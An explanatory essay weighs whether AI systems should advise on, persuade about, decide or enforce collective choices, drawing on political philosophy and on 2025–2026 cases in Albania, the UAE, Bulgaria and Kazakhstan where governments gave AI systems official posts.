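# Should AI enforce collective choices or only advise on them?

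## What is the difference between advising, persuading, deciding and enforcing?

A collective choice is a decision made for a whole group that applies to every member, including those who disagree with it. A city council makes one when it closes a street to cars, and a parliament when it sets a tax rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the usual reason for having such choices, which is that large groups face problems such as violence, disorder and war that call for one coordinated response. People disagree so widely about these problems and their remedies that a common response is hard to organise unless some body has the power to issue directives and enforce them. Some anarchist philosophers reject this argument and think political authority gets in the way of better solutions.

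Erman and Furendal (2023) observe in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* that many authorities already rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems to process data, automate decisions and detect suspected fraud. They call this "governance by AI", as distinct from the rules that people make for the technology. In 2025 and 2026, some governments went further and gave AI systems official posts of their own. The dispute over whether AI should enforce collective choices or only advise on them is about how far such use may go. It has more than two possible answers, because an AI system can also persuade or decide.

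### Four roles in a town short of water

An invented town can illustrate the differences. It has 40,000 residents and one reservoir, which holds 900 million litres. The town uses 10 million litres a day, or 250 litres per person, so the reservoir will be empty in 90 days. The town's AI system reads the meters and weather data and forecasts no useful rain for 150 days. To make the water last that long, the town must cut its use to 6 million litres a day, an average of 150 litres per person.

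The arithmetic doesn't determine how to share the cut. If every resident got an equal quota and nothing were set aside for business, the market gardens and the laundry would close. Keeping them open would leave households with less than 150 litres per person. Residents disagree about this, and the town needs one answer.

In an advisory role, the system supplies facts, forecasts or recommendations, and people decide. It gives the council the 90-day figure, works out how each sharing plan would affect households and businesses, and may recommend one. The council debates, votes, and is free to choose another plan.

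When persuading, the system tries to win people over to one option, but they still decide. It writes leaflets in favour of the equal quota, answers residents' objections in chat, and sends each councillor the argument most likely to convince them.

A system has a deciding role when its output takes effect unless someone intervenes. For example, it might publish a quota every Friday that takes effect on Monday unless a council votes it down.

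An enforcing system makes people comply with a choice by penalizing violations or making them impossible. It might fine a household that exceeds its water quota, or it might shut the household's valve. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, distinguishes these methods and calls the second "technological management", a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A household can pay a fine and keep using water, but it can't do that once the valve is shut.

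Only deciding and enforcing are binding, but advising and persuading also involve power. On Lazar's account, one agent has power over another by affecting that person's interests, changing their options, or shaping their beliefs and desires. Advice works by shaping beliefs and desires. Lazar gives the example of people searching for health information during the Covid-19 pandemic. Online platforms had to choose what to show first and what to leave out, and they had no neutral way to choose. The drought town has the same problem on a small scale. If the system gives the council three plans for sharing water, a fourth plan that it left out has little chance of getting a vote.

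### Two relations

The phrase "enforce or advise" combines two separate questions. The first is whether the system advises the people who make the choice or decides in their place. The second is whether it informs the people who must live by the choice or compels them to follow it. Either answer to the first can go with either answer to the second, so there are four possible arrangements.

| | The system informs residents | The system compels residents |
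|---|---|---|
| **The system advises the council** | The council sets the quota after reading the forecast. The system texts each household its daily use. | The council sets the quota after reading the forecast. The system shuts the valve of any household that exceeds it. |
| **The system decides unless the council objects** | The system sets the quota and tells residents what it is. Compliance is left to them, or to human inspectors. | The system sets the quota and shuts the valves. |

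In the top right arrangement, which is easy to overlook, the machine has no say over the quota but controls the taps. Objections to machines choosing for people do not apply here, but objections to harsh or mistaken enforcement do. The reverse is true of the bottom left arrangement, where the system controls no valves but has taken over the decision about whether the market gardens survive. Persuasion can occur in either relation, since the system may try to persuade councillors before the vote or residents after it.

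A referendum only partly merges the two groups, even though everyone who must live by the quota also votes on it. John Stuart Mill explained why in *On Liberty* (1859). The people who exercise power are not always the people over whom they exercise it, he wrote, and self-government in practice means the government "of each by all the rest". A market gardener who loses the referendum lives under a choice that other people made. A system that only advised the voters may still enforce that choice on the gardener by closing the valve.

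### Hobbes on counsel and Mill on compulsion

Thomas Hobbes devoted a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) to the distinction between advising and deciding, because an order and a piece of advice can both be phrased as "do this", and people confuse them. He defined a command as telling someone to act "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it". Counsel also tells someone to act, but the speaker's reasons are about how it would benefit the hearer.

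Hobbes argued that a person can have a duty to obey a command, for instance after promising to obey, but never a duty to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring counsel falls on the person who ignores it. This reason suits a private person better than a council, since 40,000 residents run out of water if the council ignores a sound forecast. Hobbes also noted that a person who covenants (makes a binding promise) to follow counsel turns it into a command. If the drought town's council resolved to adopt whatever quota the system recommends, the system's recommendations would become orders, even though its output would look the same.

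In the same chapter, Hobbes calls the persuasive role exhortation, which he defined as "counsel vehemently pressed". The speaker stops reasoning strictly about consequences, appeals to passions and common opinions, and uses metaphors and other tools of oratory. Hobbes took the vehemence as a sign that the speaker is after his own benefit, and he thought a counsellor who exhorts when he should advise is corrupt even if the advice is good. He also held that exhortation is useful only before a crowd, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. An AI system that chats with every resident separately does not fit this account, because it addresses a crowd but each member can interrupt it.

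Hobbes wrote mostly about the ruler and the ruler's advisers. Mill was concerned with the second relation, between those who hold power and those who live under it. He thought a person's own good is a reason for "reasoning with him, or persuading him, or entreating him, but not for compelling him". In his view, only preventing harm to others can justify compulsion, which includes penalties as well as direct force, so both the fine and the closed valve need that justification. By this principle, the drought town's council may compel a household to cut its water use, because water poured on a lawn is no longer available for the neighbours to drink. If the council's only reason is that shorter showers would make the resident healthier or thriftier, it may argue for them but not shut the valve.

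Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, applied the distinction to government as a whole. He contrasted "authoritative" intervention, which uses commands and penalties, with intervention that gives advice and information or sets up a public service alongside private ones. He argued that the authoritative kind needs a much stronger justification, and that the burden of proof lies on whoever proposes the prohibition. He conceded that the milder kind usually has one compulsory part, the tax that funds it. For example, residents of the drought town who never look at a forecast still pay for the system that produces it.

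### Authority, legitimacy, coercion and autonomy

Authority is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply. Philosophers call this practical authority and distinguish it from theoretical authority, which gives people reasons for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a doctor's diagnosis as an example of theoretical authority and a speed limit as an example of practical authority. If the drought system has a good record, its forecast is a reason to believe that the reservoir will be empty in 90 days, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to use less water. That duty requires a directive from a body with the right to issue one.

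Most theorists add that such a directive gives people a reason to comply because of who issued it, whatever its content. Residents would be as obliged to follow a quota of 140 or 160 litres as they are to follow one of 150, provided the council stayed within its powers. This view keeps half of Hobbes's definition of command but drops his claim that whoever commands seeks his own benefit. One can also hold that a government is justified in enforcing its rules but deny that anyone has a duty to obey them. On that view, the town may rightly shut a valve, and a resident who fills buckets at a neighbour's tap does no wrong merely by disobeying.

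Legitimacy is the moral standing to exercise power. It applies to bodies smaller than the state, and the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy's *Legitimacy* lists local municipalities among those whose legitimacy can be questioned. Sociologists often use the word differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces their usage to Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its members believe in it. A survey in which most residents trust the water system would therefore show that they see it as legitimate, but not whether it has the moral standing to exercise power. Legitimacy also differs from justice. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that institutions can be legitimate and still unjust. For example, a properly elected council can adopt a quota that treats the laundry unfairly.

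Lazar divides the moral question about power into three parts: what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. A water quota might pass the first test because it shares the water fairly. It could fail the second if residents were given no explanation and no way to appeal, and the third if the company that sold the system had chosen the formula. On this view, good results alone do not answer the objection that one party is ruling another.

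Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, which determines a person's bodily movements, from volitional coercion, which arranges matters so that the person acts to avoid harm. A fine for overuse is volitional coercion. The closed valve fits the physical type only loosely, because it moves nobody's body. It fits better with the philosopher J. R. Lucas's account of force, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. For Lucas, force is at work when a person, despite all his efforts, cannot do what he wants to do and otherwise could.

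Philosophers disagree about whether an act must be wrongful to count as coercion. In the broader usage, common in political philosophy, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces rightfully, and so does a town that imposes a fair fine. Philosophers also disagree about whether social pressure counts. Suppose the system fined nobody but published the names of the heaviest users every week. Mill, who wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion", would have counted this as a means of control, while the Stanford entry's definition excludes mere disapproval.

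Nearly all theorists also assume, as Kiener reports, that a person or a group does the coercing. On this view, when a valve closes at a limit the council voted for, the council is coercing the resident and the machine is its tool. Lazar thinks this description fails once a system acts on what it has learned by itself, too fast and at too large a scale for its operators to control effectively. Such a system may hold power in its own right.

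Autonomy is the capacity of a person, or of a people, to act on reasons they have weighed themselves. For a person, this takes more than freedom from interference. Theories of positive freedom, as Lazar summarises them, also require an adequate range of options and the abilities and information to choose well among them. A resident with 150 litres who can choose between watering the garden and doing the washing keeps some of that capacity. For a people, the nearest equivalent is collective self-determination, in which enough members shape their common life according to their values. Coercion and deception both threaten autonomy. A misleading campaign for the equal quota would not shut off anyone's water, but any residents it misled would be acting on reasons they had no fair chance to weigh.

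### The role on paper and the role in practice

A system's legal role can differ from its actual effect. Erman and Furendal point to the many cases in which a human "formally makes the decision" that a machine has recommended. Suppose the drought town's bylaw says that only the council may set quotas, but the council adopts the system's recommendation without discussion forty times in a row because no member can check the model. The system is legally an adviser, but in practice it sets the quotas. The council has kept formal authority, the legal right to make the decision, but has lost real authority, which is control over the outcome.

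A system with the formal power to decide can also be treated as an adviser. This would happen if a bylaw put the system's quota into force every Monday, but the council met each Saturday and rewrote the figure. Wording can also make an order look like advice. Hobbes observed that people with a right to command often put their orders "in the tune and phrase of counsel" to soften them. If a text message "suggests" 150 litres and the valve closes an hour later, the message is an order.

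Arrangements in which the system decides unless someone objects are the hardest to classify, because the answer depends largely on what silence means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for treating silence as consent. Everyone must understand that silence counts as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, giving it must not be difficult, and the consequences of dissent must not be bad enough to deter people from it. Simmons was writing about citizens and states, but the conditions also suit a town council. If councillors get the water quota on Friday evening, need a quorum to reject it by Monday and have no second forecast to compare it with, their silence is weak evidence that they agree. If they can vote by telephone on Saturday with a hydrologist on the line, the same bylaw leaves them much more control over the water.

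## What roles have governments given to AI systems so far?

Between June 2025 and June 2026, four governments announced high-level state posts for AI systems. Albania presented one as a minister, and Kazakhstan gave one a vote on the board of its sovereign wealth fund, the only vote among the four. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an advisory member of its Cabinet, and a Bulgarian minister invited a robot onto an advisory council. The titles don't reliably show how much power the systems have. Albania's system has the grandest title, but the country's Constitutional Court found that it holds no office. Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers that the law bars the fund's AI system from the board.

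| System | Title | Legal power | Known effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella (Albania) | Virtual minister, presented as in charge of public procurement | None of its own | Helps people obtain documents online. Its procurement role was still in preparation in November 2026. |
| SKAI (Kazakhstan) | "Digital independent member" of a board of directors | A vote, which the regulator's reading of company law rules out | Votes "for" on practically every item at six meetings, like the other members |
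| National AI System and Cabinet AI Advisor (UAE) | Advisory member, later adviser | Recommendations only | None documented for any particular Cabinet decision |
| Council of AI systems (Bulgaria) | Informal advisers to one ministry | Expressly none | None documented |

### Albania's minister without an office

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian state's website for public services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his next government. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report from that week, he said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". Public contracts have long been a source of scandal in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030. The government did not explain how people would supervise the system or protect it from manipulation.

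Rama was describing a role with the power to decide, since whoever awards a tender chooses which company gets the money. The legal texts gave Diella a much smaller role. Two presidential decrees of September 2025, which appointed Rama prime minister and named his Council of Ministers, made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A columnist in Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) pointed out the same month that Albania's constitution requires human ministers, and called the appointment a clever marketing ploy. He also asked who would care about Diella's legal title if it could clean up procurement better than a human minister.

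Thirty-nine lawmakers of the opposition Democratic Party argued before the Constitutional Court that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister responsibilities with no basis in the constitution or in law. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

The request failed on three grounds (Radio Nacional, 2026). First, the disputed passages addressed only one person, the incoming prime minister, and the procedure the deputies had used allows the court to review only general rules. Second, the deputies complained that the president had intruded on the powers of other state bodies, but a group of deputies may bring such a dispute only over a power that belongs to the group itself, and they had identified none. Third, the court found that the rules on who may become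 a minister didn't apply, because the decrees had not made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers or an official of any constitutional body.

The court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data faster. Diella has no legal personality, which means the law doesn't recognise it as a holder of rights and duties, and it has no capacity to act independently. It isn't a ministry either, because according to the passages of the ruling in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), it has no organisational structure, assets of its own or legal responsibility for its acts. These points concern Diella's legal status, not how closely officials would check its output. A tool without legal personality can still determine who wins a contract if nobody checks its output.

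The majority also commented on AI in government generally. It held that the constitution and the law create public powers and assign them to particular bodies and officials. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that using a technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" such a power. Wherever a system's results may affect people's rights, the judges wanted a clear and foreseeable legal framework, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone tampers with its data. The official who holds the legal power remains responsible and can't use the technology as an excuse.

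Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported that the court declined to examine the merits of the lawmakers' claims, and that the decrees stay in force because the challenge failed. The court did not rule that the arrangement is constitutional. Under its reasoning, the less power the decrees gave Diella, the less there was for the court to review, so the title's lack of power helped to protect it.

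Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have examined the merits and struck the provisions down. In their view, a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the idea that calling Diella a minister was only a political choice or a matter of image, since the law regulates how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised. Their dissent answers the columnist's question, since people have a reason to care about the title if it tells them whom to hold responsible for a bad award. A third judge agreed with the outcome but thought the first ground was enough. The judge objected that the majority had ruled on questions the lawmakers hadn't asked, and warned that this could make it harder to bring those questions to court later.

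Later in November 2026, when the government presented a new model of centralised procurement, Rama described a more modest job for Diella than he had before. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella "is being prepared" for it. Businesses would no longer have to collect documents in order to bid, because Diella would draw them from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise technical specifications, budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids. According to the agency's summary, humans will still make the decisions. That is in some tension with Diella's supervisory role, because the official who signs the award may have little left to decide if a system has helped to write the specifications and evaluate the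 bids.

Diella's documented work so far is on e-Albania. 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported a video message, played with Diella's avatar, in which the government claimed that Diella had had over 3 million interactions since January 2025 and had helped issue more than 160,000 documents. The message described the overhaul of procurement as still to come. Rama did cite progress in procurement, saying that direct negotiations without prior notice fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. Diella can't have caused much of that fall, because it did not exist for most of the period and the system it is meant to run had not yet been built.

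### The Emirati Cabinet's adviser and the plan for services

The UAE called its AI system an "advisory member" of the Council of Ministers, not a minister. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, from June 2025, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would take this role from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It would support decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. The announcement doesn't show that any system was operating in January 2026.

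The UAE launched a system called the Cabinet AI Advisor on 2 September 2026, when the Cabinet approved it. It consists of 32 specialised AI advisers, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. They analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare them with practice abroad and recommend a course of action. It is unclear whether this is the system promised in 2025, renamed, or a second one. The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves them has some influence over what ministers hear, much as the drought town's system did when it left a fourth plan off its list.

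At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a potentially more important system for issuing Cabinet decisions "within a governed framework", with support from AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and the Cabinet AI Advisor. Its stated purpose is continuity of work and speed. It is unclear from the announcement whether the software would draft decisions and send them to every minister for approval, or issue decisions between meetings unless a minister objects. The second arrangement would give the software a deciding role.

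The official position is that ministers still decide. In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), published nine days after the launch, Mohammed Alketbi, an expert from a national training programme, said AI agents would help carry out decisions and monitor their results but would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. Sultan AlRaeesi, an AI policy expert from the same programme, wanted clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability as the system's role grows. These are individual experts' views and don't show what the Cabinet's internal rules require.

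The UAE also has a larger, separate plan to use AI in public services. In April 2026, the Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. "AI is no longer a tool," wrote Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, in a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. "It analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time." His post describes a binding role, unlike the cautious descriptions of the Cabinet's AI adviser. But an agent that decides licence applications would apply existing rules to individual cases, while the Cabinet makes rules for the whole country, so someone could accept AI in either role and reject it in the other.

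The service plan was still at an early stage in September 2026. WAM reported in *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026) that the first phase had gone into training staff, surveying government services and setting priorities. The projects themselves were to start in the next phase. The prime minister's description of a system that "decides" and "executes" was therefore a statement of ambition.

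The government of Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates, has also begun to use AI in its meetings. Its Executive Council first met with an agentic AI platform on 17 September 2026. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) describes AI tools that "shaped discussion on key public programmes". Sheikh Khaled, the council's chairman, approved an expansion of the emirate's Liveability Strategy and a nurseries project there. The article does not indicate what the council would have done without the platform.

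### Bulgaria's council of robots

Bulgaria's case is the smallest and legally the simplest. On 23 June 2026, at a technology conference in Sofia, Innovation Minister Ivan Vasilev asked a humanoid robot named Robert to become his adviser. The robot accepted, called the minister's position "more important than ever" and urged Bulgaria to take a leading position in AI. *Minister of Innovation and Digital Transformation Establishes a Council of Robots* (2026), from the national broadcaster BNT, describes an informal council made up entirely of AI systems, with no authority to make decisions or replace anyone. Vasilev promised that he would always set the direction himself. The council advises one ministry and has no seat in the Cabinet.

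AZERTAC's *Innovation ministry to create advisory council of robots* (2026) relays a more cautious account from the Bulgarian News Agency, in which Vasilev "announced plans" for the council. He also planned to invite another humanoid robot, Sophia, and robot developers from around the world. The ministry said that AI systems can analyse problems without fatigue, political interests or institutional bias. Inviting developers weakens this claim, because companies that build and sell robots have an interest in what a government thinks about robots, even if only their robots attend the council.

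The council has probably not done any work. Fakti.bg's *Minister Vasilev* reported that when the ministry described a national programme for AI in public administration in December 2026, the partners it named were technology companies and research institutes, including INSAIT. Vasilev promised that people will make the decisions, and Albania's government later made a similar promise about procurement. The promise should be easier to keep in Bulgaria, where the council is meant only to offer viewpoints, questions and recommendations, than in Albania, where Diella is to oversee the evaluation of bids.

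### Kazakhstan's digital board member

Kazakhstan's state holding company, Samruk-Kazyna, manages about $96 billion in public assets. On 2 October 2025, it presented a neural network called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors" with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model in a closed computing system and uses material that includes regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the company's chief executive, said that "technology and people are starting to make decisions together".

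The first board meeting with SKAI took place the same month, under Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) records one contribution from SKAI, a report that purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% on the year before. This information was useful, but a spreadsheet could have supplied it. According to the same page, SKAI can also generate "recommendations and decisions on each agenda item", and its analysis is expected to reduce the influence of human factors.

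In January 2026, Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, disclosed SKAI's voting record at a government briefing, which BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* reported. He said SKAI had taken part in six board meetings with three to seven items each, which implies between 18 and 42 votes in total. The system produces a conclusion on every item and votes on that basis. He said it had voted "for" on practically all of them, like the other members.

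In the same month, the Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) published a letter from the country's financial regulator. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, a report by the Russian news agency TASS, quotes it. The regulator wrote that under Article 54(1) of the law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may sit on a board of directors. This rule is mandatory for every such company, including state-owned ones. The regulator added that an independent director must have professional judgement and personal and fiduciary responsibility (a duty to act loyally in the company's interest). QAMS had asked the regulator because it opposed the appointment, and it also asked the prosecutor general for a legal assessment. The regulator's reply is an official reading of the law but not a court judgment.

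In late August 2026, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page still listed SKAI as one of eight members. The page labelled four of the seven people "Independent Director" and SKAI only a member. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the government appointed a new chief executive, and Tokayev criticised ineffective boards and ordered a reform package within a month. The August listing therefore doesn't show whether SKAI is still on the board, or whether it will remain there after the reform.

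### What does a vote add if it always agrees?

A vote that always joins the majority never changes a result. Suppose the eight-member board decides by simple majority and everyone votes. If the seven people split 4 to 3 and SKAI joins the four, the outcome is the same as it would have been without SKAI. If it joins the three, the vote is tied 4–4, and the board's rule for ties determines the outcome. SKAI could cast the deciding vote only if one person were absent and the other six split evenly. According to Ospanov, nothing like this had happened by January 2026.

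The regulator's objection has therefore had little practical effect on the fund. If the directors all vote the same way, their decisions stand even without SKAI's vote. If they split evenly, SKAI's vote would decide the outcome. Because the regulator thinks no machine may cast that vote, anyone who disliked the outcome would have a strong reason to go to court.

When a board is nearly unanimous, no single director's vote changes the result, so SKAI's record should not be judged more harshly than a human director's. Human directors can still be useful by asking questions or getting a bad proposal withdrawn before the vote, and SKAI's conclusions might have the same effect. SKAI's agreement could also be useful as a second opinion, but only if the system would have objected to a bad proposal.

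Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the proposals that reach a board are sound, and that the system approves 95% of the sound ones. If it also approves 95% of the unsound ones, a proposal it approves is still 80% likely to be sound, so its approval carries no information. If it approved only 40% of the unsound ones, a proposal it approved would be about 90% likely to be sound, and one it voted against would be 25% likely. This more critical system would vote against about 16% of all proposals, or roughly three in 18 votes or seven in 42. A record of almost unbroken approval therefore fits the uncritical system better, but it also fits a critical system on a board that hardly ever sees an unsound proposal. The voting record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. SKAI's use of the board's past decisions gives some reason for suspicion, since a system that has learned from what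 a board approved may tend to approve what the board approves next.

What the agreement shows also depends on whether directors read SKAI's conclusion before making up their minds. If they did, they may have followed the machine, and its real authority could be considerable even though its vote never counted. If they had already decided, SKAI may have added only the appearance of an independent check. The fund could show which happened by recording each director's view before SKAI's conclusion arrives, and any changes to a proposal afterwards. Ospanov's "practically all" also allows for a few items on which SKAI did not vote "for", and what the board did with those would be more informative than all the approvals together.

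Taking away SKAI's vote would not necessarily reduce its influence. In January 2026, Zhakupov told the government that AI would play a part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*. He used the name SKAI for a family of corporate AI systems, one of which already supplies live production and financial data from several of the fund's companies. If the regulator's view prevails and SKAI loses its seat, the directors could still receive its conclusion on every item, with SKAI legally classed as an adviser.

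## Would better judgement give an AI the right to decide?

Officials who gave posts to AI systems in 2025 and 2026 often defended them by pointing to human failings such as corruption, fatigue and political interests. That is a claim about the quality of decisions. It takes a longer argument to conclude that a machine should make them:

1. Some collective choices have better and worse answers.
2. An AI system finds the better answers more reliably than people do.
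3. Whoever finds the better answers more reliably should decide.
4. So, for those choices, the AI system should decide.

People made versions of this argument long before computers existed. Plato wanted the wise to rule, and Mill proposed extra votes for the educated. Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a philosophy blog, divides the case for it into three tenets. In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher Estlund (2007) accepts the truth tenet, that some political questions have correct answers, and the knowledge tenet, that some people know those answers better than others. He rejects the authority tenet, that knowing better gives someone a right to rule.

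### Are there better answers, and would a machine find them?

The first premise is hard to reject. In the drought town, a plan that empties the reservoir on day 100 is worse than one that makes the water last 150 days. Estlund extends this to moral questions using only a minimal notion of truth, in which "it is true that gender discrimination is unjust" follows from "gender discrimination is unjust". But the premise covers only some choices. The choice between saving the market gardens and saving the laundry may have several defensible answers and no best one.

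Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, disputes the premise that a machine would find better answers, because he thinks no algorithm can settle political questions well, however good the technology becomes. He argues that an algorithm needs a defined problem, while politicians often disagree about what the problem is. In a town short of water, for example, one councillor may blame low rainfall while another blames leaking pipes. He also thinks that politics begins where information runs out, since someone may still have to choose between several options after the town has heard every expert and run every model.

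Innerarity's picture of algorithms is dated. He describes "if… then" decision trees and binary categories, and says a child can recognise a cat after seeing two pictures while a machine needs an enormous number. Language models like the one behind SKAI accept vague questions and can suggest different ways of framing them, so these examples no longer show that machines can't handle ambiguity. But his point about choices that the evidence doesn't settle does not depend on the technology. If the evidence favours neither the gardens nor the laundry, an AI that reads evidence better has no advantage in choosing between them, and neither do people. The decision then has to go to someone for a reason other than competence. Innerarity's reason is that a democracy's decisions get their legitimacy more from the people's authorisation than from their quality.

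Even where the evidence does point one way, an AI system should be compared with the whole council rather than its average member. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy*, takes this point from Aristotle. The best performer on a test would score lower alone than in a team with the next best few. An AI system that beats every councillor might therefore do worse than a council that reads its forecasts and adds what the members know. Aristotle allowed one exception, a person so much wiser than everyone else that consultation would add nothing. Estlund also points out, in the AI's favour, that the value of discussion doesn't depend on everyone having a vote, since a ruler could listen to all the residents and then decide alone.

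Large numbers of voters can also be more reliable than any one of them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that, in a vote between two options of which one is correct, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right slightly more often than not and their errors are independent. If each voter is right 51% of the time, a majority of 1,000 is right about 73% of the time and a majority of 10,000 about 98%. (Estlund calls the result for 1,000 voters almost certain, which overstates it.) If each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 10,000 is right only about 2% of the time. Estlund declines to base democracy on the theorem, because many choices have more than two options and because people who share a prejudice can do worse than chance. Whether the machine judges better than the voters is therefore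 an empirical question, and the answer depends on the kind of choice. It is reasonable to suppose that the machine is better at forecasting the reservoir.

### Would residents do better by obeying?

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Raz asked how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is justified by the service it provides to the people under it. Of all theories of authority, this one most favours giving a reliable machine the right to decide.

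The theory starts from reasons that people already have. A household in the drought town has reasons to keep the reservoir from running dry, to leave enough for the neighbours and to keep its own vegetables alive. A directive should be based on reasons like these, not on the convenience of whoever issues it. The main test is the normal justification thesis. *The Service Conception* states that a person must conform better to those reasons if they intend to be guided by the authority's commands than if they don't.

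Suppose that each week the household must either cut back further or hold steady. It chooses correctly in 60% of weeks when it guesses for itself and in 90% when it follows the system's quota. On these figures, the quota easily passes the test.

Passing the test changes how the household should reason. Himma, in *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's view that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends", which Raz calls pre-emption. The household shouldn't weigh the quota alongside its own opinion about the weather, because the quota already takes the weather into account.

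The same figures show why. If the household and the system make their mistakes independently, they disagree in 42% of weeks, and the system is right in 86% of those disagreements. A household that sided with itself in half of them, chosen at random, would be right only 75% of the time overall, losing half of what it would gain by always following the system. But pre-emption has limits. A quota that took account of rainfall and total demand doesn't replace a household's reason to use more water when its kitchen is on fire.

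Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that conforming to the right reasons be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. How much water the town can draw in a week meets this condition, but whether a resident should spend her 150 litres on roses or on baths probably doesn't, even if a machine could predict which would make her happier.

So the service conception gives the system a strong claim to authority over the weekly total. The households' need to coordinate strengthens that claim, because even a resident who forecasts rain brilliantly can't know what 39,999 other people are about to do. The claim weakens when the quota also settles who has to cut back. We can't say that residents conform better to their reasons by obeying a quota that closes the laundry unless we already know how much the laundry matters compared with the gardens. The independence condition,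 though stated for a single person, may also apply here, since a town might have more reason to settle its own character than to have it settled well.

Residents must also be able to tell that the system passes. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises this requirement, which she describes as being able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate. A system whose forecasts nobody has checked would fail this requirement, however accurate they were.

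Under Raz's theory, people also have no reason to obey the system rather than the council if the council adopts the system's figure every Friday, because a household does exactly as well by obeying the council. The system has the better claim to obedience only if the council makes the figures worse, for example by relaxing the quota before each election. In a town where that happened often, the theory would give a real argument for letting the system's figure take effect without a vote.

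Darwall (2011) objects to the theory in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*. He argues that helping someone comply better with their reasons is the wrong kind of reason for having authority over them. A spendthrift might manage his money better by obeying a frugal neighbour, but the neighbour would have no standing to complain if the spendthrift disobeyed and bought a boat. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* object that sound results can't fully account for democratic authority. On their view, a council's quota may bind a resident partly because of how the council adopted it, and a machine can't gain that kind of authority by forecasting better.

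### What makes the expert the boss?

Estlund objects to the third premise by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor knows more than the patient about the illness, but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and expertise can seem to provide one.

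His own proposal is that nobody has authority or may coerce others without a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. A racist who thinks his own race should rule can't veto a justification, because his objection is unqualified. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because rejecting the pope's expertise is neither crazy nor vicious.

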